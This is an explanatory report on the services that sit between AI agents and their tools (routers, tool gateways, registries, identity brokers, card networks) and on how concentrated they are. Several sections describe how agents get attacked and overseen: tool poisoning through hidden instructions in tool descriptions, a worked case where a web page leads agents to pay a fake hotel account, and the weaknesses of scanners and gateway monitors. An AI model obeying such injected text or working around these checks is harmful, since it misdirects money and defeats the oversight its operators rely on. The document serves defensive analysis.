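# Shared intermediaries for AI agents: oversight, outages and surveillance

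## What are agent intermediaries, and what passes through them?

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Agents write and test code, answer customers' queries, book travel and pay for things. A chain of services run by other people usually sits between an agent and whatever it acts on. One service starts the agent, another carries its prompts to an AI model, and another checks its credentials. An agent intermediary is any service in this chain. Whoever runs one can record, limit or stop the actions of every agent that uses it.

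### Agents, tool calls and MCP

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. A language model plans how to make progress on a task, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, the outcome returns to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. By this definition, a system without the loop is not an agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The principal sets the goal and may approve the big steps, but leaves most individual actions to the agent.

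The model can only produce output such as text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request like "send this email" that goes to outside software. An example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, contains a method ("tools/call"), the name of a tool ("search_docs") and one argument, the query "MCP spec". A call that buys a plane ticket has the same structure. The message's headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so an intermediary can route or refuse the call from the headers alone. The message also doesn't depend on any earlier one, so the intermediary doesn't need to remember previous messages.

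That example follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents connect to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 because every new data source had needed its own custom implementation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the standard in early 2025, and Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation that December, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of a related protocol. In MCP, the host is the application that a person uses, such as a chat assistant. A client inside the host manages the connections. A server offers the tools, and the client can ask it for a list of them before calling any. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) points out that the host brokers all access between the model and the servers, so even the simplest set-up contains one intermediary,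 the host itself.

### One flight, seven intermediaries

A worked example in Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, starts with a person who tells an assistant to book a flight from London to New York next week. A booking server offers tools for search, seat selection, reservation and payment. Suppose that the person works for a large company, and that the company has set up its agents with every kind of intermediary available. (Most real deployments have fewer, or buy several in one product.)

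The request arrives at an orchestration platform, a service that starts, schedules and coordinates many agents. The platform starts a travel agent and hands it the request. Hand-offs like this are prone to error. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot passes a contractor's trip to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. They propose a form with fixed fields, so that an empty "departure airport" field stops the booking until someone fills it in. An orchestration platform is a good place to require such a form, because the hand-offs already pass through it.

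To plan the trip, the agent sends its prompt to a router, which forwards it to one of several AI model providers, perhaps the cheapest or whichever is working that day. With each prompt, the agent typically resends its whole working context, including the original request, the search results so far and maybe the traveller's passport details. Encryption protects this material on its way into and out of the router, but inside the router it is readable text.

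If a task calls for a flight search and the company has no tool for it yet, the agent or its developer looks in a registry, a directory of tools. The registry's operator carries none of the later traffic unless it also hosts the tools, but its listings influence which software the agent trusts. Errico and colleagues note that publishers can enter the official MCP registry without a security review by proving that they own a domain or a code repository. They also describe two unofficial packages for the messaging service Slack that had official-sounding names when Slack itself offered no MCP server.

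The agent's calls to search, choose a seat and make a reservation then go through a tool gateway, which applies rules to each call and forwards it. The company can use these rules to enforce its travel policy, for example by allowing only economy class and requiring a human to approve any fare above a set price. The gateway records each call and the response.

Before changing a booking, the airline needs to know whom the agent is acting for. An identity broker vouches for the agent and issues or holds the credentials it uses elsewhere, often a short-lived token that replaces the employee's password. The broker doesn't need to know the itinerary. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant for disputes, in which a trusted intermediary would keep the link between an agent and a legal identity confidential and reveal it on a justified request. Internet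 providers can similarly share subscriber information in a criminal investigation.

Some airlines will have no MCP server, so the agent has to use their public websites. Its request goes to a web edge network, a firm such as Cloudflare that receives a site's traffic first to filter out attacks and speed up delivery. This intermediary works for the airline, and the traveller's company may not know which firm it is. An agent can declare itself in its request headers, with a marker such as Web Bot Auth, or try to pass for a human visitor.

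The last step is the payment. A card network carries an authorisation request from the airline's bank to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. Some networks now mark purchases made by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent paid.

Products differ in the details, but a typical division looks like this:

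| Intermediary | Readable content | Credentials | Logs | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration platform | The task, hand-offs and results | Often the agent's own access keys | Which agent did what, and when | Can pause or end an agent |
| Router | Prompts and model replies | Keys to the model providers | Model used, cost, sometimes full text | Can block a prompt or withdraw a model |
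| Registry | Tool descriptions; traffic only if it hosts the tool | Publishers' accounts | Searches and downloads | Can remove a tool |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls and their results | Keys to the tools | Each call and the rule it met | Can block a single call |
| Identity broker | Names and permissions | Tokens for many services | Sign-ins | Can revoke a credential |
| Web edge network | Pages and forms of the sites behind it | The sites' encryption keys | Visitors' addresses and requests | Can turn away a visitor or a class of visitors |
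| Card network | Amount, merchant, card number or a substitute | Substitute card numbers | Payments | Can exclude a merchant; the card's issuer declines single payments |

How much an intermediary can see does not determine how much its refusal matters. A router's operator may be able to read almost everything in the task, while a card network's operator learns little about why anyone is flying but can refuse the payment just before money is spent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar contrast. The deployer, the firm that runs an agent and serves it to users, generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while the provider of a single tool knows only what concerns its own service. If the ticket turns out wrong, an investigator may need records from several of these firms, and Reid and colleagues warn that each organisation's logs stay within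 that organisation unless someone builds a way to combine them.

### Why put a hub in the middle?

The company could skip much of this chain by giving its agent a key to the airline's booking system and letting it call the airline directly. One reason to use a hub instead is that it leaves fewer connections to maintain, each with a credential to renew and a rule to keep up to date. If M agents each connect directly to N tools, there are M × N connections. If each agent and each tool connects once to a hub, there are M + N. For 200 agents and 50 tools, that is 250 connections instead of 10,000.

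This is the extreme case, since few agents need every tool. If each agent uses only k tools, there are M × k direct connections, and a hub needs fewer whenever k is greater than 1 + N/M. For the company with 200 agents and 50 tools, the threshold is 1.25, so a hub needs fewer connections once each agent uses two tools. For a small firm with 3 agents and 30 tools, each agent would have to use more than 11 tools before a hub reduced the number of connections. Hubs therefore become more attractive as a company adds agents, which is easy to do.

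MCP reduces the number of connectors that developers have to write, though people often credit it with reducing the number of connections, as a hub does. *A2ABreak* explains that without a shared standard, each combination of AI model and tool needs its own custom connector. Connecting 5 models to 20 tools would then take 100 connectors, compared with 25 under a standard. But two hundred agents that all use MCP can still hold 10,000 separate connections to 50 tools, with no intermediary. A common standard makes a hub easier to build, because a gateway then has to handle only one format. Unlike a standard, a hub has an operator who could read the traffic or switch it off.

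Gateways also give an organisation more control. Errico and two colleagues recommend using one as a single enforcement point, where the organisation can authenticate users, scan outgoing data for secrets and record every action. They all work for companies that sell security or MCP products, so they are not neutral, but the problem they describe is real. MCP makes authentication optional, and they cite a count of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without it. A company can't fix other people's servers, but it can block its own agents from using them, and a gateway lets it do this once for all its agents.

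When a hub stops, every agent behind it loses all the tools they reach through it, whereas a broken direct connection cuts off only one agent from one tool.

### A company's own gateway and everybody's

How much that matters depends on who shares the hub. If a bank runs a gateway for its own agents and the gateway breaks, those agents stop and the bank's customers may be affected, but agents at other banks keep working. If a provider runs one gateway service for thousands of organisations, a fault can reach all of them in the same minute, an intruder might find all their credentials in one place, and a change in the terms of service applies to every one of them. People call both arrangements "gateways", and arguments about the risks can easily confuse the two, although only the shared provider creates a risk across society.

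It is not always easy to tell whether an intermediary is private or shared. A company may rent its "private" gateway from a vendor that runs many other customers' gateways on the same systems. Reid and colleagues describe a growing market for whole agents supplied as a service, through products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents. Where a vendor runs an agent for an organisation, they treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, under that organisation's authority. That seems right for deciding who is responsible for the agent's conduct, but it leaves out the vendor's other customers, who matter most when assessing outages and break-ins. A more useful test for those risks is to ask who else would lose service if the vendor's systems failed.

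By that test, the company in the flight example may well own its tool gateway and orchestration platform, but it is very unlikely to own the card network or the edge network in front of the airline's site. A few large providers may serve many organisations at such points, which makes relying on them a public concern as well as a technical convenience.

### From visibility to infrastructure

The idea of governing agents through the services around them is older than MCP. In June 2024, Chan and colleagues argued for "visibility", by which they mean "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They assessed three ways to get it. Agent identifiers show the other party that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks behaviour as it happens. Activity logs let investigators reconstruct events. Monitoring does not require logging, since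 a filter can block a message without keeping a copy. This matters to business customers with secrets to protect.

Each measure needs someone who can attach the identifier, run the filter or keep the log. For most agents, the paper proposes the deployer, whose systems already carry the inputs and outputs. For agents that people run themselves, it proposes tool providers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power. A financial institution could, for example, restrict access for agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer.

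The same paper also states the case against well. If agents take over much of what people do, information about agents is also information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people are, because the deployer is a "central intermediary", and governments or deployers could abuse that. If useful tools are open only to agents from certified deployers, users will feel pressure to choose those deployers, however intrusive their logging. The paper mostly suggests limits as remedies: standards that are voluntary at first, identifiers only for high-risk tools, and no more access to records than a legitimate purpose needs.

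In 2025 Chan and colleagues widened the idea to agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which improve road safety by changing the road instead of training the driver. Agent infrastructure overlaps with intermediaries, but the two categories are not identical. A format for agent identifiers is infrastructure, but nothing passes through it. A router that only forwards prompts is an intermediary, and it probably becomes infrastructure in their sense only when someone adds a monitor or a rule.

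They assign agent infrastructure three functions: attribution, interaction and response. Attribution links actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. The token that lets the airline identify whose agent is calling does this, and so would a certificate about how an agent handles sensitive data. Certificates are only as reliable as the certifier. TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

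Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others. It includes agent channels, which keep agent traffic separate from other traffic. If a malicious prompt were spreading from agent to agent, an airline could close its agent channel while human customers kept booking. It also includes oversight layers, which have a monitor to detect when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface that lets a person or a trusted automated system step in. Other examples are protocols for messages between agents and commitment devices such as escrow.

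Response covers incident reports and rollbacks, which undo what an agent did, for example by cancelling a ticket it bought by mistake. Sellers may resist rollbacks because demand is harder to predict when buyers can reverse their orders. Chan and colleagues add that easy reversal could make users and developers careless.

Not all of these functions need a shared intermediary. According to the paper, oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them, while agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. So a company can get a good deal of oversight from its own gateway. Attribution between strangers is harder to do alone, since both sides have to accept someone's word, and it probably creates the strongest incentive to use large shared intermediaries.

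### Who makes the rules

In a study published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues examine agents that belong to strangers. They sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent in the system and can choose the rules. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The participants may write those rules together, or a mediating platform such as a marketplace may set them. The platform can enforce common message formats, keep a log that no single participant can alter unnoticed, and look across all the agents for patterns that no participant could detect alone. Open environments have no central authority, and it is safest to assume that an unknown agent may be hostile.

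A single trip can involve all three settings. When the travel agent consults the company's own expenses agent, one organisation governs both. When it books through a marketplace whose terms the company and the airline have both accepted, shared rules apply. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller's agent that arranges a journey with the agents of hotel and train companies. Some of those would be agents it had never dealt with, under no common rules. Organisations can also change setting by accident. A help desk that a firm built for human customers leaves singular governance when a customer first sends an agent to it, and the firm may not notice.

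Reid and colleagues interviewed firms in mid-2026 and found that most agents still worked inside one organisation or in narrow, closely guarded customer-facing roles. Shared and open settings were less common, but they have the least oversight. In an open environment, no platform sits between the participants, so nobody can monitor all the agents and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads among them.

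Open deployments still rely on intermediaries, including large firms, for individual steps. The study counts Agent Pay as an example of open deployment, and its payments run over a card network with its own rules. In the open setting, though, no operator is responsible for the whole interaction. For identity, Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, the free service that made encrypted websites nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent, and Reid and colleagues think no single party has the standing or funding to build one.

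Suppose somebody did build one, or a few commercial providers grew into the role. Their operators could trace a fraudulent booking to its principal and suspend a runaway agent wherever it was operating. But an outage at one provider could leave travellers on several continents without tickets, and its staff, or a government with leverage over them, could track a person's movements or quietly refuse to serve them. Both the oversight and the risks arise because agents' traffic passes through the intermediary. Can agents have the oversight without the widespread outages and the power over users, and if not, when does the oversight justify those risks?

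## How concentrated are they, and why?

Researchers have measured concentration most closely for remote MCP servers, which agents reach over the internet, and their estimates differ about tenfold. For routers, gateways and orchestration platforms, publicly available figures mostly measure popularity and give little idea of market share.

### 76 servers, 65 on one network

In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tested 179 servers from two public registries. These were all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts the servers it lists. The Smithery servers were those ranked 1–50, 201–250 and 1,001–1,050 by use. Only 76 of the 179 accepted a connection within five seconds, probably because nobody was maintaining many of the others. Sohail dates the measurements to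 June 2025 but cites a 2026 release of the scanning software, so they may be more recent.

Sohail then looked up which network, or "autonomous system", each server's address belonged to. An autonomous system is a set of internet addresses that one organisation runs. Cloudflare's network had 65 of the 76 servers, or 85.5%.

Sohail expressed this as one number using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure in competition policy. The HHI is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 when one firm has the whole market and 1/N when N firms have equal shares. It is also the probability that two servers picked at random are on the same network, if the same server can be picked twice.

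The table works the sum for all 76 servers, and then again without Smithery's 56, assuming that all of those are on Cloudflare.

| Network | All servers | Share squared | Without Smithery | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 65 | 0.7315 | 9 | 0.2025 |
| Google Cloud | 3 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.0225 |
| Amazon | 3 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.0225 |
| AS400940 | 3 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.0225 |
| AS397273 | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0025 |
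| Microsoft | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **76** | **0.736** | **20** | **0.275** |

In whole numbers, the first sum is (65² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) / 76² = 4,254 / 5,776 = 0.736. The inverse of the HHI, about 1.4 here, is the number of equal-sized networks that would produce the same score.

### One registry's choice of network

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on Smithery. All 56 of its reachable servers use addresses under one domain that Smithery runs, and none of the 20 from the official registry do. Sohail doesn't break down the networks by registry. But only 20 servers came from elsewhere, so at least 45 of Smithery's must be on Cloudflare, and the shared domain makes it likely that all 56 are. If so, the other 20 are split 9, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 across six networks, for an HHI of 110/400, or 0.275. Giving the two registries equal weight would then make the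 overall HHI about 0.54.

Sohail's weighting is reasonable for these two registries alone, since *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) put the official registry at about a tenth of Smithery's size in February 2026. But there are many other places to find servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) gathered more than 10,000 servers from several sources and compared three other registries. It found 862 servers in all three and 3,494 in only one of them, MCP.so.

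Outside Smithery, Cloudflare's share of MCP servers is similar to its share of the rest of the web. Cloudflare has 9 of 20 MCP servers, or 45%, though one server more or less would change that by five points. For comparison, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, looked up the addresses of the million most popular websites in February 2026. Of the address records they could match to a network, Cloudflare had 40.0% and Amazon had 16.9%.

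So Sohail's 0.736 mostly reflects Smithery's decision to put the servers it hosts behind Cloudflare, rather than thousands of developers independently choosing Cloudflare. A Cloudflare outage like the one in November 2025 could still cut off all of those servers, but Smithery could end this dependency by changing supplier.

Two other limits apply to the whole sample. Sohail counted servers, not traffic, so a server that nobody calls counts as much as one that handles a million calls a day. And because Cloudflare often stands in front of other firms' machines, some of the 65 servers may run on Amazon's or Google's computers. This matters little for outages, because a Cloudflare outage cuts agents off from the server either way, but it matters more for working out who stores the data or who could switch the server off.

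### Is that a lot?

Sohail compares the result with 0.25, the threshold above which US authorities used to call a market highly concentrated. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 merger guidelines set that threshold, expressed as 2,500 on a scale that runs to 10,000, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800, or 0.18. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 version, according to Global Legal Post. As the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates, a market of five equal firms scores 2,000, which is above the current threshold, while six equal firms score only 1,667.

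A score of 0.275 exceeds both thresholds, but the old one only slightly. Small samples also inflate the HHI, because it counts each server as matching itself. The chance that two different servers from the 20 share a network is (9 × 8 + 3 × 3 × 2) / (20 × 19) = 90/380, or 0.237. That counts as highly concentrated under the current guidelines but not under the ones Sohail used.

The guidelines are also a test for mergers, so a score above 1,800 isn't illegal in itself. It supports a presumption against a merger only if the merger would also raise the score by more than 100 points. Sohail writes that remote MCP servers are more concentrated than most markets that have attracted antitrust scrutiny, but the comparison is loose because authorities normally use shares of a defined market, while Sohail uses a count of servers.

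A much larger count in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* suggests that hosting is less concentrated. Censys, a firm that scans the public internet, had found 12,520 MCP services on 425 networks by April 28, 2026. Amazon had 22.4% of them and the German host Hetzner 4.5%. Cloudflare wasn't among the eight largest networks. Censys didn't publish a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), but its figures imply one below 0.07, equivalent to at least 14 networks of equal size, even if every service outside the top eight sat on a network as large as the eighth.

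The two methods probably err in opposite directions. Sohail started from names in registries, while Censys scanned addresses and found that 61.5% of the services it detected answered at a bare numerical address. A server behind Cloudflare usually responds only to requests that use its domain name, so an address scan can easily miss it. Scans also pick up tests and short-lived projects. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 live servers on one day in July 2026 and found 193 of them gone three days later. The true figure for the remote servers that agents actually use is probably somewhere between the two, which is a very wide range.

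Use may be more concentrated than server counts suggest. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers and matched some of the servers to download records. Servers published by established companies such as PayPal and GitHub offered 8,469 of the tools, fewer than 5%, but accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads, or 58%. These figures don't measure dependence on hosts, because most of the downloads are for servers that run on the user's own machine, and installing a server isn't the same as calling it. But they do show that weighting every server equally can be misleading.

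### Logins that keep inspectors out

Sohail also checked how many servers an outsider could inspect. A careful gateway operator will want to read a server's tool descriptions before connecting an agent to it, because an attacker can hide instructions in them that the agent's model may follow. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Scanners can search for these instructions automatically, but only if outsiders can view the server's tools.

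Of Smithery's 56 reachable servers, 53 required a login and the other three failed during the connection. Of the 20 from the official registry, 10 required a login, 7 were open and 3 failed. In total, 63 of the 76 servers required a login. Sohail could scan only the seven open servers, and the scanner rated them all safe. Sohail had also wanted to predict unsafe servers from public signs such as their registry descriptions, but couldn't because there were no unsafe examples to learn from.

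Smithery puts every server behind one central login system. The system uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. The login applies however careful a server's developer is, so this platform default probably explains most of the difference, though Sohail cautions that security-minded developers may simply prefer Smithery.

Sohail calls the result a "Security-Observability Tradeoff" because the logins that keep attackers out also stop people without accounts from checking the tools for hidden instructions. A gateway operator can get an account and then scan the tools, as Sohail advises, and Smithery can presumably read the description of every tool it hosts. Independent researchers lose the most, because they can no longer easily inspect the whole market. Everyone else then has to rely more on the platform's own checks, and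 Smithery has had a serious security flaw.

As one remedy, Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. It would resemble Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use for encryption. Researchers could scan the log without an account, and a gateway could check that the description it receives after signing in matches the one in the log. Sohail offers this as a direction for further work, not a tested solution. The log would cover only descriptions, so a tool with a harmless description could still do harm when an agent calls it.

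Sohail's servers are better protected than most. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned for live servers and found 7,973, of which 40.55% offered their tools without any login. Most of the servers without a login that they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

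### Models, chips and routers

Intermediaries have suppliers too, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map them in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 and had a language model extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 relationships. They reviewed 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and found that 45 were fully correct and one had the wrong status. They couldn't verify the other four.

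Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most relationships. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to other groups. The same five firms have the most of these links, led by Google with 574 and OpenAI with 496. In computing hardware, NVIDIA has 165 and AMD, the next highest, has 48. Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these firms.

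The ranking partly reflects the method, because the searches began with a list of 36 model providers that included all five. Cen and colleagues also count reported relationships, so a small pilot project can weigh as much as a contract worth billions. On this measure, the HHI among companies is only 0.020 overall and 0.054 for computing hardware, although the best-connected tenth of companies hold 80% of the relationships. The HHI can be low even when relationships are very unevenly distributed if there are thousands of small participants. Cen and colleagues expect that the HHI would be higher if it were based on revenue instead of relationships.

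They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the best-connected companies' share has grown since late 2023. But they report that 1/HHI has risen too, which means the HHI has fallen, so their measures disagree.

The best evidence on how concentrated routers are comes from popularity figures that Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. OpenRouter, a hosted service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. LiteLLM, which they call the dominant open-source router, has about 40,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its packaged version has been downloaded more than 240 million times. It has far fewer users than that, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Each organisation can run its own copy of LiteLLM, so its popularity doesn't give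 one company access to everyone's prompts, but a flaw in the shared code could affect many organisations.

### Why traffic gathers in a few places

Much of the cost of a good intermediary is fixed. Somebody has to build the login system, watch for attacks and keep up with changes to the standards, whether the service has one customer or thousands. MCP's first version set no login requirement for remote servers, and Zhou and colleagues list three revisions in 2025 that introduced login rules and then changed them. A platform can make each change once for all its customers. If keeping up cost $60,000 a year, a developer with one server would pay all of it, while a platform with 3,000 servers would pay $20 per server.

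Doing this work alone is also risky. Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. These risks give developers good reason to accept a ready-made login and the network that comes with it.

Shared hosting doesn't make servers secure by itself, though. Padilla notes that several popular hosting platforms, including Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, don't require a login by default. Of the 414 servers Padilla tested, 380 had no OAuth login, although some used simpler protection such as a fixed access key. Smithery's servers are better protected because Smithery made a login the default. Other hosts could do the same without becoming larger, so security isn't a strong argument for having only a few hosts.

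Bundling also draws customers to large firms. A company that already rents computing from Microsoft or Amazon can add an agent platform to the same account without vetting a new supplier or handling a separate bill. Gundelach and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai similarly sell bot detection along with faster delivery of web pages. Model firms also build in tools that others offered first. Stein describes an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar connection to its chat assistant the following April, and OpenAI did so in August. After that, most users had little reason to look for the unofficial server.

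Ownership ties may strengthen these bundles. Cen and colleagues found documents linking Microsoft and OpenAI in 48 months. Investment featured in all 48 and the supply of products or services in 39. A cloud firm with a stake in a model developer has a reason to promote that developer's models to its customers, though the documents don't show how often this determines what customers buy.

Network effects are the last cause, and their strength varies. A registry with more tools attracts more users, who attract more developers. But developers can easily list the same server in several registries, and some do: *From Docs to Descriptions* found 862 servers in all three. This makes concentration in a single directory less likely. Using several registries is harder when the registry also runs the server, holds its users' logins and keeps its records. Network effects are probably strongest for identity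 brokers, which depend on others recognising them.

### What pulls the other way

Open standards make it easier to leave a platform. A developer can move an MCP server to another host without rewriting it for each AI model, and an agent that uses MCP can switch to a competing tool. User permissions and logs are harder to move than code. If the old platform handled the logins, users may have to grant access again, and the company may lose its logs.

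Open-source gateways let organisations avoid a hosted service, and their use seems to be growing fast. Between October 2025 and early 2026, the number of LiteLLM installations that Censys could see online rose by 97%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. Over the same period, the number of addresses with any visible AI service rose by about 61%, from 183,000 to 294,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Both figures leave out installations that their owners have properly hidden from the internet, so they are a better guide to growth than to the total.

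Building a tool server has also become easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026. If an agent can write the connection it needs in a few minutes, a registry's long list of ready-made tools is less attractive. Agents could also help maintain private gateways, which would reduce the advantage that large platforms get from spreading their fixed costs.

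But self-hosting often removes only one dependency. A company that runs LiteLLM on a machine rented from Amazon has its own router, so no router firm can read its prompts or cut it off. If Amazon's cloud fails, the router still stops. If the company sends all its prompts to OpenAI or Anthropic, an outage there will also stop its agents.

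## What can an intermediary see and stop?

An organisation that depends on an intermediary gets a checkpoint that its agents don't control. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for companies that run their own agents, puts the main checkpoint at the tool call, because that is where the model's text becomes an action. A gateway there can refuse a payment before any money moves.

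Safeguards inside the model are less reliable. Agents act on text they can't verify, so a model may make a payment because it read on a web page that a manager had approved it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attacks in which someone without authority tried to get an agent to act, running each attack five times per model. Of the 14 models that completed the test, the best refused all eight attacks every time and the worst refused only three. The most expensive model refused four. In a separate test, two models that refused a malicious instruction in a short document tried to follow it in some longer ones.

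A rule on a separate machine applies in the same way whichever model makes the request and however long the document is. The gateway also records tool calls, which can help to show whether an agent was copying a file for its user or for a thief. *ADR* (2026) points out that ordinary security software records files and processes but not these calls.

### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose the travel agent from the flight example has chosen a £640 economy fare and calls the airline's reservation tool. The gateway must identify the agent and the employee it is working for. It can't do this if the whole company shares one access key, because the log then shows the same name beside every action. Errico and colleagues recommend a separate login for each user, which also lets the operator cut off one person without disrupting the others.

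With Kodathala's gateway, a person's software signs each of their messages with a secret key, and the agent has to cite the latest signed message when it calls a tool. Someone who writes on a web page that the finance director wants a first-class ticket can't forge the director's signature. But if that text misleads an agent already working for the director, the agent can cite a genuinely signed message, and only the permission rules can stop the purchase.

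A list of allowed tools isn't enough to enforce those rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. The tool is ordinary, but setting the number to zero shuts the program down. So the gateway sends details of the agent, user, tool and arguments to a policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow the call. For the flight, the policy might require economy class, a fare below £800 and a passenger on the staff list.

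Tools can change after someone has approved them. Errico and colleagues note that almost all agent applications make a server's new tools available automatically, so an update could give an agent the power to delete files without anyone choosing it. A gateway can refuse any tool that isn't on its list and ask an administrator to review it. The gateway can also store a fingerprint of each approved tool description, which makes later edits easy to spot.

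The gateway then reads the contents of the call. It might let a passport number through to the airline but remove it from a call to a restaurant guide, and block anything that looks like a password. When the airline replies, the gateway can strip out formatting that attackers use to hide instructions.

This inspection is probably the least reliable step. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that reads a server's tool descriptions before the agent starts. The scanner flagged 15.9% of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of those without one, so an alarm was no evidence of tampering. If 10 sessions in 10,000 involved a tampered server, the scanner would catch one or two of them and raise more than 1,600 false alarms.

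The scanner checked only descriptions, so it could not detect a tool whose code had changed while its description stayed the same. Reading the tool's replies may not help either. In tests reported in *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026), language models that read a full record of the agent's activity missed nearly all the compromised tools, because the descriptions and replies looked just like the originals. Models that read the network traffic caught many of them, but also raised many false alarms. Like the first group of models, a tool gateway normally has access only to what goes into the tool and what comes out, not to what the tool does in between on someone else's server.

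If the call passes inspection, the gateway counts it against a rate limit and may also hold it for human approval. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes a gateway, MCP Guardian, that includes such approvals. Human approval suits rare, high-stakes decisions. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each request, an agent that makes one call per second would keep 30 reviewers busy.

Once the call is approved, the gateway attaches the airline's access key and forwards the call. In Kodathala's design the agent never holds the key, so it can't reach the airline's tool without going through the gateway.

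The last step is to log the call. Errico and colleagues would record the user, the time, the session, the original request, the tool, its arguments and its response, with secrets blanked out. In Kodathala's log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite all of it without detection, unless the operator regularly stores the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

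An intermediary can do all this quickly. In Kodathala's measurements, the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make a decision, while the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to respond. Network travel, heavier content scans and human approvals would add further delay.

### Tracing a harm through several agents

A log becomes much more useful when every entry from the same task carries the same trace ID, a label that each agent passes on to the next. Suppose a company discovers that it has paid a £2,300 deposit to a hotel that doesn't exist. The operator looks up the payment, finds its trace ID and retrieves everything else with that label:

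| Time | Agent | Working for | Action | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Planner | Employee 417 | Starts a hotel search agent | Allowed |
| 10:02:40 | Hotel search | Planner | Reads a hotel's web page, which gives a bank account ending in 8841 | Allowed |
| 10:03:05 | Hotel search | Planner | Recommends the hotel and passes on the account number | Allowed |
| 10:03:20 | Planner | Employee 417 | Asks the payment agent to pay the deposit | Allowed |
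| 10:03:31 | Payment | Planner | Pays £2,300 to the account ending in 8841 | Allowed, below the £2,500 limit |

Reading upwards from the payment, the operator can see that the account number came from the web page and that the payment agent followed its instructions. Without the trace ID, the operator would have to match three agents' records by time and guess which search led to which payment.

The operator can then search in the other direction, from the page to the other agents that read it, and check whether any of them has a pending payment to the same account. An operator that serves one company can do this only for that company, but one that serves thousands could, if its contracts allow, warn all of them within minutes of the first complaint. This is probably the best argument for a shared intermediary over a private one.

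The method fails when an agent or tool drops the trace ID, which is likely when a task crosses into another firm's systems. Errico and colleagues treat tracing across many tools and data sources as an open research problem. A log also records the order of events but not the model's reasons. In the hotel case, the account number connects the page to the payment, but an operator won't always have such a clear link.

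### 60 calls or 12,000?

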